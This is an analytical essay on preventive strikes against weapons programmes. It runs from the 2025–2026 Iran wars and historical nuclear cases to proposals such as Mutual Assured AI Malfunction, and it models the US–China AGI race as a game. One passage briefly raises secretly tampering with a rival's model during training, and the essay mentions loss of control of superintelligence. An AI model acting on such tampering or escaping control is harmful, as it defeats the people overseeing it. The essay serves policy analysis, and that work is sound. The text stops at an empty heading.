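Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about thirty people. Its response to the United States, a missile attack on an American air base in Qatar, was much milder. Trump said Iran had given advance warning of that attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. A ceasefire came after twelve days of war.

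The June 2025 ceasefire with Iran lasted eight months. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Their stated reasons included Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles, its support for armed groups abroad and its killing of protesters at home. American officials also spoke of overthrowing the government, so the war was only partly about a coming weapon. Officials called the attack pre-emptive, but it was preventive, because much of their argument was about what Iran might do later.

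This time Iran retaliated much more heavily. It attacked Israel, American bases and neighbouring Arab states, and hit commercial data centres in March. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record. By November, the war had cost the US military an estimated $48.3 billion.

*US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, May 2026) describes a Washington think tank's assessment that the strikes had badly damaged Iran's ability to turn uranium into a working weapon. But after five months of war, the IAEA estimated that Iran still had enough 60% enriched uranium for up to ten bombs if it enriched it further, according to Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. Both reports can be right, since the first is about the people and workshops needed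 to build a weapon and the second is about the nuclear material.

Nobody can say how long the delay will be, because the attacks also ended most of the inspections. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the United States threatens it. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, which suggests that its own knowledge is incomplete.

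Before June 2025, inspectors could measure Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium. On the day before the 2026 war, they could not confirm whether Iran had stopped enriching, according to Firstpost's *UN nuclear watchdog says Iran blocks access to bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The June 2025 attack reduced Iran's capabilities but left its enemies less certain about what remained. Since states sometimes attack on ambiguous evidence, this uncertainty may have made the 2026 war more likely.

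### What separates the two groups?

| Possible attacker and target | What the target could do in return | Knowledge of the sites | How close the bomb seemed | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Overrun western Europe | Poor | Years away | No |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Start a large war in Asia | Partial | Months away by late 1964 | No |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Use a few nuclear weapons and a huge army | Fairly good | China already had it | No |
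| India and Pakistan, 1980s | Bomb Indian nuclear sites | One main plant | A few years away at most | No |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Shell Seoul | One main complex | Very close | No |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Little, while it was fighting Iran | One main reactor | Years away | Yes |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Fire missiles, at great risk to itself | One main reactor | Years away | Yes |
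| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | Fire missiles | Good, but some sites deeply buried | Disputed | Yes |
| The United States, Israel and Iran, 2026 | Fire missiles and block oil exports | Much worse than in 2025 | Unclear | Yes |

The target's ability to retaliate separates the two groups best. Every country in the top five rows could do terrible damage to the attacker or its allies, while Iraq and Syria could do little. Iran could do more, but it had limited its retaliation against the United States in 2025, which may have led American leaders to expect an easier war in 2026 than they got.

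Knowing where to strike seems to matter less than one might expect in a state's decision to attack a rival's programme. Fuhrmann stresses that Iraq and Syria each had one main site whose loss would stop the programme. But Pakistan and North Korea also had obvious targets, and nobody bombed them. The United States and Israel attacked Iran twice even though it had several sites.

Governments feel the strongest pressure to attack when a rival is close to getting a new weapon, but by then the programme is larger and harder to destroy. An early attack is easier to carry out but harder to justify to others. In a study of many countries, Robison and his colleagues found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to building a nuclear weapon and falls sharply once it has one. Yet the raids on single reactors in Iraq and Syria, which destroyed their targets with little harm to the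 attackers, came when neither country was about to build a weapon.

These cases also help explain why Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation had so little effect. A history of violence may lead states to consider attacking, but whether they go ahead may depend on the consequences they expect. The United States had fought both China and North Korea, and India had fought Pakistan three times. All three pairs were statistically likely to go to war, but each time the would-be attacker backed off after considering the consequences. An analysis that groups attacks with plans for attacks could easily miss this. But nine cases are too few to be sure, and several of the differences between them occur together.

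Would-be attackers also repeatedly asked other governments for help. Kennedy sounded out Moscow about striking China, and Moscow later sounded out Washington about striking China and then South Africa. India wanted to act with Israel, and Olmert asked Bush for help. Most of these approaches failed, but in 2025 the United States, which had the only bombs suited to Fordow, agreed to join the strikes on Iran.

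None of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons suffered a deliberate military attack on its programme before it succeeded. This is more likely due to the choice of targets than to the effectiveness of attacks. Attackers picked countries that were weak, isolated or already at war, and that would have had trouble building a bomb anyway. Germany's wartime programme, which the Allies attacked by sabotaging and bombing a heavy water plant in Norway, turned out to be far from building a weapon.

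### How far does the comparison carry to AI and assemblers?

The biggest difference between these cases and the feared war over AI is who would be attacking whom. In the peacetime raids, a stronger state hit a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. If China attacked American AI, the weaker state would be attacking a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann mentions only four cases in which anyone considered or attempted an attack on the nuclear sites of a nuclear-armed state. The only attack carried out was Iraq's missile strike on Dimona, during a war Iraq was already losing. He also notes that every non-nuclear state whose programme was attacked was undemocratic, so there is no example of a state bombing a democracy to keep it from getting the bomb.

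A nuclear bomb is also much easier to recognize than a decisive lead in AI. A nuclear programme has a known product and needs materials that inspectors can weigh. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% is enough for one bomb if enriched further, and other countries can detect a test explosion. Nobody can say how much computing power would give a state a decisive advantage, or what test score would show that an AI model provided one. Governments argued for years about Iran even while inspectors were measuring its uranium, so they would probably find it even harder to agree about an AI model inside a private company.

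Many firms develop AI commercially, so an attacker would find it hard to identify one site that mattered or to limit the damage to the programme it feared. The difference from nuclear weapons is partly one of degree, because nuclear technology has civilian uses too. India made its first nuclear explosive with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Israel bombed Osirak even though it was officially a civilian reactor under inspection. China therefore might not be reassured to learn that an American data centre belonged to a company with ordinary customers.

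A bigger difference is that an unfinished bomb is useless as a weapon, while each new AI model can help with software, research and cyberattacks before anyone reaches AGI. A rival might never see a last chance to act, which makes a sudden attack less likely. But the leader could also use its existing models to defend itself, which Iraq couldn't do with an unfinished reactor. A state that waited for clear proof might then face a harder target than it would have a year earlier.

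The history of the bomb also gives some reason to doubt that a new weapon will be as decisive as rival states fear. Fuhrmann cites an analysis of more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to change an opponent's behaviour. It found that states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than states without them. Begin, Kennedy and others feared the worst before they had the facts, and some were ready to use force as a result.

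The first assembler that could copy itself would be a fairly clear threshold, like a first nuclear test. At that point the whole programme might be in a single laboratory, which would be an even smaller target than Osirak. But like AI, assemblers would need no uranium or giant enrichment plant, and their raw materials would be common chemicals, so the laboratory could be hard to find. A rival that didn't find it in time might first learn of the breakthrough from the arms buildup that followed.

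## Could an attack stop a rival's programme, and would threatening one keep the peace?

Israel could end work at Osirak in a single raid because it knew which building mattered and Iraq could not easily replace it. An attacker of an AI or assembler programme would first have to recognize that a breakthrough was near, and would then need to know which site mattered and that it would be hard to replace. The delay would also have to outweigh the victim's retaliation. In the earlier worked example, where the attacker lost 2 by attacking, an attack was worthwhile only if it delayed the breakthrough by at least three periods.

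### What would the attacker have to destroy?

A large data centre is the easiest target to find. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that developers of the best AI need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so big and hot that they are hard to put underground.

The attacker is worried about a trained model or a research method, and neither has to stay in one building. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in a file that its owner can copy to another site. An algorithm may be an idea that a dozen researchers carry in their heads.

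| Target | How easy it is to find | What could survive an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centre | Satellites can see it | Researchers, methods and copies of the model elsewhere |
| Algorithm or model weights | Could be anywhere | Every other copy |
| Assembler laboratory | Possibly a few rooms | Researchers, designs and any working assembler that has left the building |

The amount of hardware is also a poor guide to what a programme has achieved. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained with well under 10²⁶ operations. The model cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and its developers gave much of the credit to better algorithms, as Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

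Even a training run of 10²⁶ operations would fit in a fairly ordinary data centre. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, manages roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. At that rate, about 29,000 chips could do 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days. They would draw about 40 megawatts, including cooling, while the largest AI data centres draw a gigawatt or more. A rival that watched only the largest data centres could miss a training run of this size.

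Hardware still matters because developers run many experiments before they train the final model. Counting a country's chips therefore gives a rough idea of how much research it can do, but not of how well the research is going.

An assembler laboratory might produce even fewer visible signs. One possible clue is that its scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The laboratories that now move single atoms publish their results, so a rival might notice if they stopped. But companies also stop publishing to protect trade secrets, so a halt would be weak grounds for starting a war.

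Timing matters even more with assemblers than with AI. If replicators regrow from whatever the attacker misses, destroying a share f of them causes a delay of:

D = T × log₂(1/(1 − f))

Here T is the doubling time.

| Share destroyed | Doublings lost | Delay at 15 minutes per doubling | Delay at one year per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 15 minutes | 1 year |
| 90% | 3.3 | 50 minutes | 3.3 years |
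| 99.9% | 10 | 2.5 hours | 10 years |

An attack that destroyed 99.9% of Gubrud's fast replicators would delay the rival by only an afternoon. To prevent that recovery, the attacker would have to strike before the first replicator worked, when it had the least evidence that one ever would. An automated industry that doubled every year would be a far better target, because the same attack would set it back a decade.

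### What happened to Amazon's data centres?

The 2026 war with Iran tested how well commercial data centres withstand attack. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, judged this to be the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

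Amazon confirmed in a statement carried by Fortune (2026) that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* reports that a fire led the UAE authorities to shut off power to a group of data centres, and that Amazon at first expected the repair to take at least a day. By 3 March the company was warning of a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Disruption in both countries lasted at least ten days.

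Amazon divides each of its regions into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. In the UAE it lost two of its three zones. The outages affected banking and payments, according to Kahn (2026). Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reports that Amazon urged customers to move their critical work out of the region. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it did work for the US military.

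A handful of drones can put a modern data centre out of action for a week or more. This supports the claim that AI hardware is physically vulnerable, but it is weak evidence that attacks could stop an AI programme. Customers could move their data and software elsewhere, and a developer could do the same with a model's weights. The data centres that were hit were also within easy reach of Iranian drones, unlike those in Ohio or Inner Mongolia. Iran was already under heavy bombardment, so it had much less to lose by attacking than a country at peace would.

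### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A year before the Iranian attacks, *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposed using this vulnerability to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first.

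The argument is that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even by overcoming their nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would watch its progress and sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could do this because AI projects are currently easy to disrupt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that governments should try to make it more stable. Delaney treats these as separate claims. Someone could expect China to sabotage American AI and still think that encouraging such sabotage would be a terrible idea.

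The threatened measures form a ladder. Espionage comes first, then cyberattacks and covert physical sabotage, and finally open strikes on data centres or their power supply. Delaney's version goes on to nuclear weapons, and he thinks the likelihood falls greatly towards the top of the ladder. To stop a dispute from climbing it, supporters of MAIM want states to:

- discuss in advance which kinds of AI project would provoke sabotage
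- begin with mild measures and escalate step by step
- build large data centres far from cities
- avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation
- develop ways to verify what each other's data centres are doing

A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas a state practising MAIM threatens to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage from AI, even if that rival has attacked nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think it is a mistake to criticize MAIM for lacking a second-strike capability.

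This difference also underlies a good objection from three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. They argue that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and its project costs 10. If sabotage succeeds, the government loses the 10, so it will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage is at least 90% likely to work. A threat of nuclear punishment can deter the government at much lower odds, because it could lose far more than 10.

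Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps racing. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If protection raised the cost of the project from 10 to 30, a 70% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to make the state give up. A government that accepted those costs and refused to negotiate would also show its rivals that it meant to dominate them. Its rivals might find that useful to know, but knowing it would probably make war more likely.

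### Would a state know when to act?

Arnold's article for AI Frontiers is mainly about how a state watching a rival could mistakenly miss a real breakthrough or sabotage something harmless. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, but the chips are for a national cloud computing service.

DeepSeek's R1 is a partial precedent for the opposite mistake. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. It gave nobody a decisive advantage, but their surprise showed that a government can track chips closely and still misjudge a rival's progress.

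There are also many places to watch. Work on AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, and dozens of sites around the world have all three, according to *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites. He thinks spying is easier for China because security at American companies is lax, although Chinese firms reveal a lot by publishing their models.

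Even a good intelligence service would raise many false alarms if real breakthroughs were rare. Suppose 5 out of 100 suspicious projects are truly dangerous, and the service correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 14 alarms, of which 4.5 are real and 9.5 are false, so a project that sets off an alarm has only a 32% chance of being dangerous. In the earlier worked example, a state that expected to lose 2 in a war would attack if the chance of danger were above 17%, so it would attack after every alarm and be wrong about two times out of three.

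Better information would help a lot. If the service wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless projects, 83% of its alarms would be real. This is the best argument for the inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja want. As they point out, poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, but a government committed to sabotaging dangerous projects will turn more of its mistakes into attacks. Arnold also points out that some of the proposed inspection tools don't exist yet, and that the spying needed in the meantime looks just like an attempt to steal the technology.

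A state also has to decide how much progress by a rival it will tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that this might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for other states to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months or years.

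It is also hard to tell from outside when a developer has crossed the line. A developer could hand its research over to AI one task at a time, so that no single day looked like the start of a recursion. Delaney raises a similar problem with computing power, which a country could increase in steps too small to provoke anyone.

Supporters of MAIM reply that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that its aircraft would never be shot down.

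These examples work because both sides would recognize a serious violation. A national blackout is obvious, and radar can show where an aircraft has been. But two governments could disagree in good faith about whether an AI company had automated 80% of its research or all of it. Vague red lines may therefore discourage an open bid for dominance, but they are much less likely to prevent a war over a misunderstanding.

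### Would sabotage stay limited?

States already spy on each other and break into each other's networks without going to war, and the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges did not lead directly to one. Threats of spying, hacking and sabotage are therefore fairly believable. Open strikes on a nuclear-armed country would be new. Delaney notes that deterrence has so far prevented major direct conflict between nuclear powers, and that China would have good reason to fear fierce retaliation for an attack on American soil.

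The victim might also see an attack as broader than the attacker intended, because data centres run many other services. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists emergency response, telecommunications, banking and healthcare among the services that now use AI agents. A strike meant to delay one AI model could shut down hospital or military systems, and the victim would have to guess whether that was the purpose. Building AI data centres in remote places would reduce deaths, but it would not prevent this confusion unless each data centre did only one kind of work.

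Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja instead regard a bid for total dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments come to understand superintelligence, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But a country that believed its AI was for medicine and economic growth would hardly accept that it had started the conflict. Escalation depends on how the victim sees the attack, and the victim's leaders may see nothing dangerous in a programme at an early stage.

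Anonymous sabotage could avoid some of this anger. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works whether or not the victim can identify the attacker, because the risk of losing a project is enough to discourage a state from pursuing it. They also say that a state can use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. That warning is hard to send anonymously. If the United States did not know whether China, Russia or a criminal gang had damaged a training run, it would not know whose line it had crossed or whom to negotiate with, and it might retaliate against the wrong country.

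MAIM might be safer than Cold War deterrence in one way. Destroying a rival's data centres doesn't destroy its missiles or its hackers, so a state that struck first would probably lose its own data centres soon afterwards. That gives each side less reason to strike first, and so reduces the risk of the spiral Arnold fears, in which each attacks because it expects the other to. This may no longer hold once a country depends on AI to defend itself.

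States that are far behind have less to fear from such an exchange. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such a country might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. This is why they want leading states to leave their projects somewhat exposed.

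### Could the victim rebuild?

The delay from a strike depends more on the supply of new chips than on the number destroyed. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of the stock but spares its suppliers. Over the next year the suppliers deliver as many chips as the country had before the attack, so it regains its old total in about eleven months. It reaches four times that total only about three and a half months later than it would have without the attack. The research it missed in the meantime would add to the delay.

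The government could also give all the surviving chips to its best AI developer. If that developer had been using a quarter of the country's chips, and the attack destroyed three quarters of the country's total, it would have as many as before. Other companies would lose all their chips, but the project that the attacker feared most would continue.

An attacker could cause a much longer delay by cutting off the supply of new chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chain is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. However, much of it runs through Taiwan and other countries that would then be drawn into the conflict, and a shortage might hurt the attacker's own AI programme. Cutting the supply would also do little about chips already installed, so it would work best years before a breakthrough, when few leaders would be frightened enough to try it.

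Delaney describes a subtler way to delay a programme than bombing it. If China secretly tampered with an American model during training, or merely claimed to have done so, the United States might not trust the model with military work, and checking it could take a long time. Such doubt could be quite effective against a decisive strategic advantage, because a state would have to trust its AI a great deal before using it to attack a nuclear power. But the United States could retrain the model under better security, and the same trick would be harder the second time.

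Bombing a building cannot destroy an algorithm, and better algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a given model. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halved each year, the 40-megawatt training run described earlier would need only 5 megawatts after three years and could be hidden in many more places. MAIM depends on a high chance of successful sabotage, so it would probably become less reliable as AI improved.

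This makes it hard to see how the balance could last for decades. Each state would gain by secretly protecting its project while its rival's remained exposed. The superpowers faced a similar problem with missile defence and signed a treaty to limit it in 1972. They could check compliance largely by satellite, because missile defences needed big radars and launch sites. A well-guarded computer network is much harder to see. Weak security would also expose a state's most valuable technology to ordinary thieves, and few governments would want to accept that for the sake of stability.

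Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can agree on a system with proper verification, and they expect the threat of sabotage to push governments to negotiate. Delaney agrees that verification is essential in the end, because without it each side would be tempted to break out in secret. Whether the time gained is worth the risk depends on how likely sabotage is to start a nuclear war and how dangerous an unrestrained race would be, and people disagree widely about both.

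### Does Washington want to bomb Chinese data centres?

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that an American think tank wanted the United States to consider bombing China's AI data centres. They were describing CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. Stokes doesn't predict AGI. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and considers the choices that the United States and China would face in four phases:

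1. Both are pursuing AGI.
2. One is on the cusp of it.
3. One has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

He warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe AGI arrive or say exactly when it happened. This would be a particular problem in the second phase, when a state has to decide whether to act before its rival succeeds.

Stokes discusses sabotage as an option for the state that is behind, which he imagines to be the United States. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, he says that state could interfere with the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and he thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He says conventional weapons could also destroy data centres, but that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries, a line a commenter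 on the forum Lemmy quoted from the coverage.

He recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might try to keep China from getting AGI. If China got AGI first, he would have the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal it. He also recommends talks with China about AI, and better ways to track progress towards AGI. None of this is a call for an attack, although an AI-generated entry in an OECD database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes it as one.

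The headlines had some basis. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. The options he discussed ranged from diplomacy to military strikes, according to a Taiwanese account, 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). The Chinese-Canadian site 华侨网 reports that they included preventive strikes before China had AGI. Stokes acknowledged that such an attack could lead to full-scale war.

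An exercise of this kind could make war less likely if it showed officials how little a strike would achieve. It could also make foreign governments think the United States was preparing to strike. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, called the idea of striking data centres over what they might do in future extremely reckless.

The strongest Chinese response came from Hu Xijin, the former editor of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, in an article for the news site Ifeng. Hu wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, as well as targets in the United States. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. Hu said that he was writing as a private citizen and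 that officials on both sides avoid discussing such a showdown in public. He said he wanted to prevent an attack by making the consequences obvious.

Other reactions were milder. In a Chinese video report, Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, interpreted the talk of attack as a sign of American anxiety. The commentary on 华侨网 noted that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said that discussing strikes so openly would still make the atmosphere more hostile.

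Hu's threat adds the punishment that MAIM lacks, and it shows how quickly the two kinds of deterrence could become mixed. He suggested firing an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead at the American mainland. American sensors could detect the launch but could not show whether the warhead was nuclear, and the president would have less than half an hour to respond. An attack meant to delay a computer program could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war.

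During this argument, the two governments were preparing for their first formal talks on AI safety, and 蕃新聞 reported that these were due in mid-September.

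## What could lower the pressure to attack first?

A government might attack a rival's AI project because it expects to lose a great deal of power, or because it distrusts what the rival would do with that power. It might also think striking first would give it an advantage, or fear that the rival will keep the technology's benefits to itself. Most proposals for keeping the peace address only one or two of these motives.

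### The race as a game

Each side's fear comes partly from the race itself, and governments race partly because they expect others to. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study this with a simple game in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at an ordinary pace or to accelerate by spending less on safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for shared dangers such as war or an uncontrollable AI.

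Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 30% chance of beating a hasty one. The table gives the average payoffs, with the American payoff first.

| Choices | Payoffs if the shared cost is 10 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |
| Only the United States accelerates | 66 and 34 | 51 and 19 |
| Only China accelerates | 34 and 66 | 19 and 51 |
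| Both accelerate | 50 and 50 | 35 and 35 |

At a cost of 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by accelerating, whether China holds back (66 instead of 60) or accelerates too (50 instead of 34), and the same is true of China. So both accelerate and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if both had held back.

At a cost of 25, the United States gets a payoff of only 51 if it accelerates while China holds back, so it prefers to hold back as long as China does too. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is a race, because a country that holds back while the other accelerates gets 19 instead of the 35 it would get by accelerating too.

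The game changes when both governments believe that:

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The right-hand side, 16 here, is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival holds back, before counting the shared cost. Restraint could become stable if governments came to see the race as more dangerous or expected less from winning it. If second place were worth 60 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating would fall to 8, and restraint would be stable even at a cost of 10. The same would happen if accelerating alone raised a country's chance of being first only from 50% to 60%.

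Knowing that AI is dangerous may therefore not be enough. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. In the model, c would be large, but the gain from accelerating would be even larger.

Both governments also have to believe that the shared cost is high enough to make accelerating a bad choice. If the United States puts it at 25 and China puts it at 10, China will accelerate whatever the United States does, and the United States, expecting this, will accelerate too. The basic model leaves this problem out because it assumes that both countries see the benefits and risks the same way.

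Real governments can also change course during the race, so Abraham and colleagues extended the game to many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Suppose the shared cost is 10, and each country agrees to hold back until the other cheats and then to race for good. A country that cheats gets 66 on average if AGI arrives in that round, and 50 if it doesn't, because both countries race from then on. Leaving aside profits from AI along the way, holding back is worth 60, while cheating is worth about 53 if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in that round and about 61 if the chance is 70%. So an agreement could work while AGI seems distant and then collapse as it gets close. The agreement also depends on each side noticing quickly when the other cheats.

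In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated rounds. In Root's one-round game, the two countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would give both the fastest economic growth. Repeated rounds strengthen the incentives to compete, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike. The two models probably differ because repeated rounds help only if the players use them to punish cheating rather than to cripple each other. Root does agree that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

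### How much trust would restraint need?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman call a game with these two stable outcomes a trust dilemma. They argue that superintelligence creates one even if the assumptions of people who want to race are correct. If superintelligence could defeat any army, the United States would be unable to defend itself against it if an American project lost control. If the project kept control, its leaders would have the same overwhelming power over other Americans, which could end democracy. Given these dangers and the risk of war, each government should prefer to hold back if it trusts the other to do so.

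In the RAND example, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost. That threshold is 64% at a cost of 25 and 20% at a cost of 80. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still work. In their own illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two figures, but the text makes the meaning clear.) With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will.

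Another of their examples shows how much the decision to build depends on the estimated probabilities. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90% sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman would also count the risks of war and of losing democracy against building, but a government that felt confident of managing those risks would still demand very strong proof that China was holding back.

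### Limiting the shift in power

Inspections could supply some of that proof, but they can also expose secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but if they see too much, they threaten the inspected country's security. For example, inspectors checking a data centre for forbidden training runs might learn how to copy the country's best model or how to attack the building.

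Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this conflict is worst for technologies that have similar-looking civilian and military uses and are spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Writing in Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in this "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it needs distinctive facilities and has a narrow range of uses.

*The Manhattan Trap* treats superintelligence as a possible exception. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would yet depend on the result. States could also keep these data centres separate from the computers that run their military AI, so that inspectors would learn little about the military systems. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training across many sites, would make control harder.

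That concession already matters a good deal, because a large training run can fit in a modest data centre. AI companies also use their commercial models to help build better ones, so a project to build superintelligence might look much like an ordinary AI company.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognize instead of limiting AI as a whole. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to have features such as special hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to rich markets. This could help with weapons already in service, but someone can turn a civilian model into a military one just by copying it to another computer. A small club of AI powers might also make countries outside it more afraid of being shut out.

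In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud suggested that states promise not to build masses of arms, or the facilities for making them, and let treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory. An enormous buildup would be easier to detect than the misuse of a single machine. He wanted agreements in place before any confrontation began, because it is much harder to ask for intrusive inspections during an arms race.

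However, a cheater with fast replicators could gain a large lead before inspectors noticed. Limits on weapons would also do little without limits on the civilian factories that could make them. Gubrud also expected weak agreements to collapse in a serious crisis. He noted that arms control has little political support except when people are afraid of war, so governments feel the least pressure to negotiate when tensions are low, even though they could achieve the most then.

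For these reasons Gubrud thought the world would eventually need a single security system. Countries would keep their own laws and customs but would no longer confront each other with separate armed forces. This goes further than any other proposal because it would remove the military rivalry that makes a shift in power frightening. But it would also require the most frightened governments to give up their own means of defence, and he recognized that a world government could become a tyranny. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, more modestly want a global security architecture that keeps competing states stable enough for people to build institutions for living with AI.

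Gubrud's call to complete nuclear disarmament is hard to reconcile with his view that nuclear weapons would continue to deter attack for some time. If states gave up those weapons before they had a working security system, they would have more reason to fear a rival's breakthrough.

### Reducing the gain from striking first

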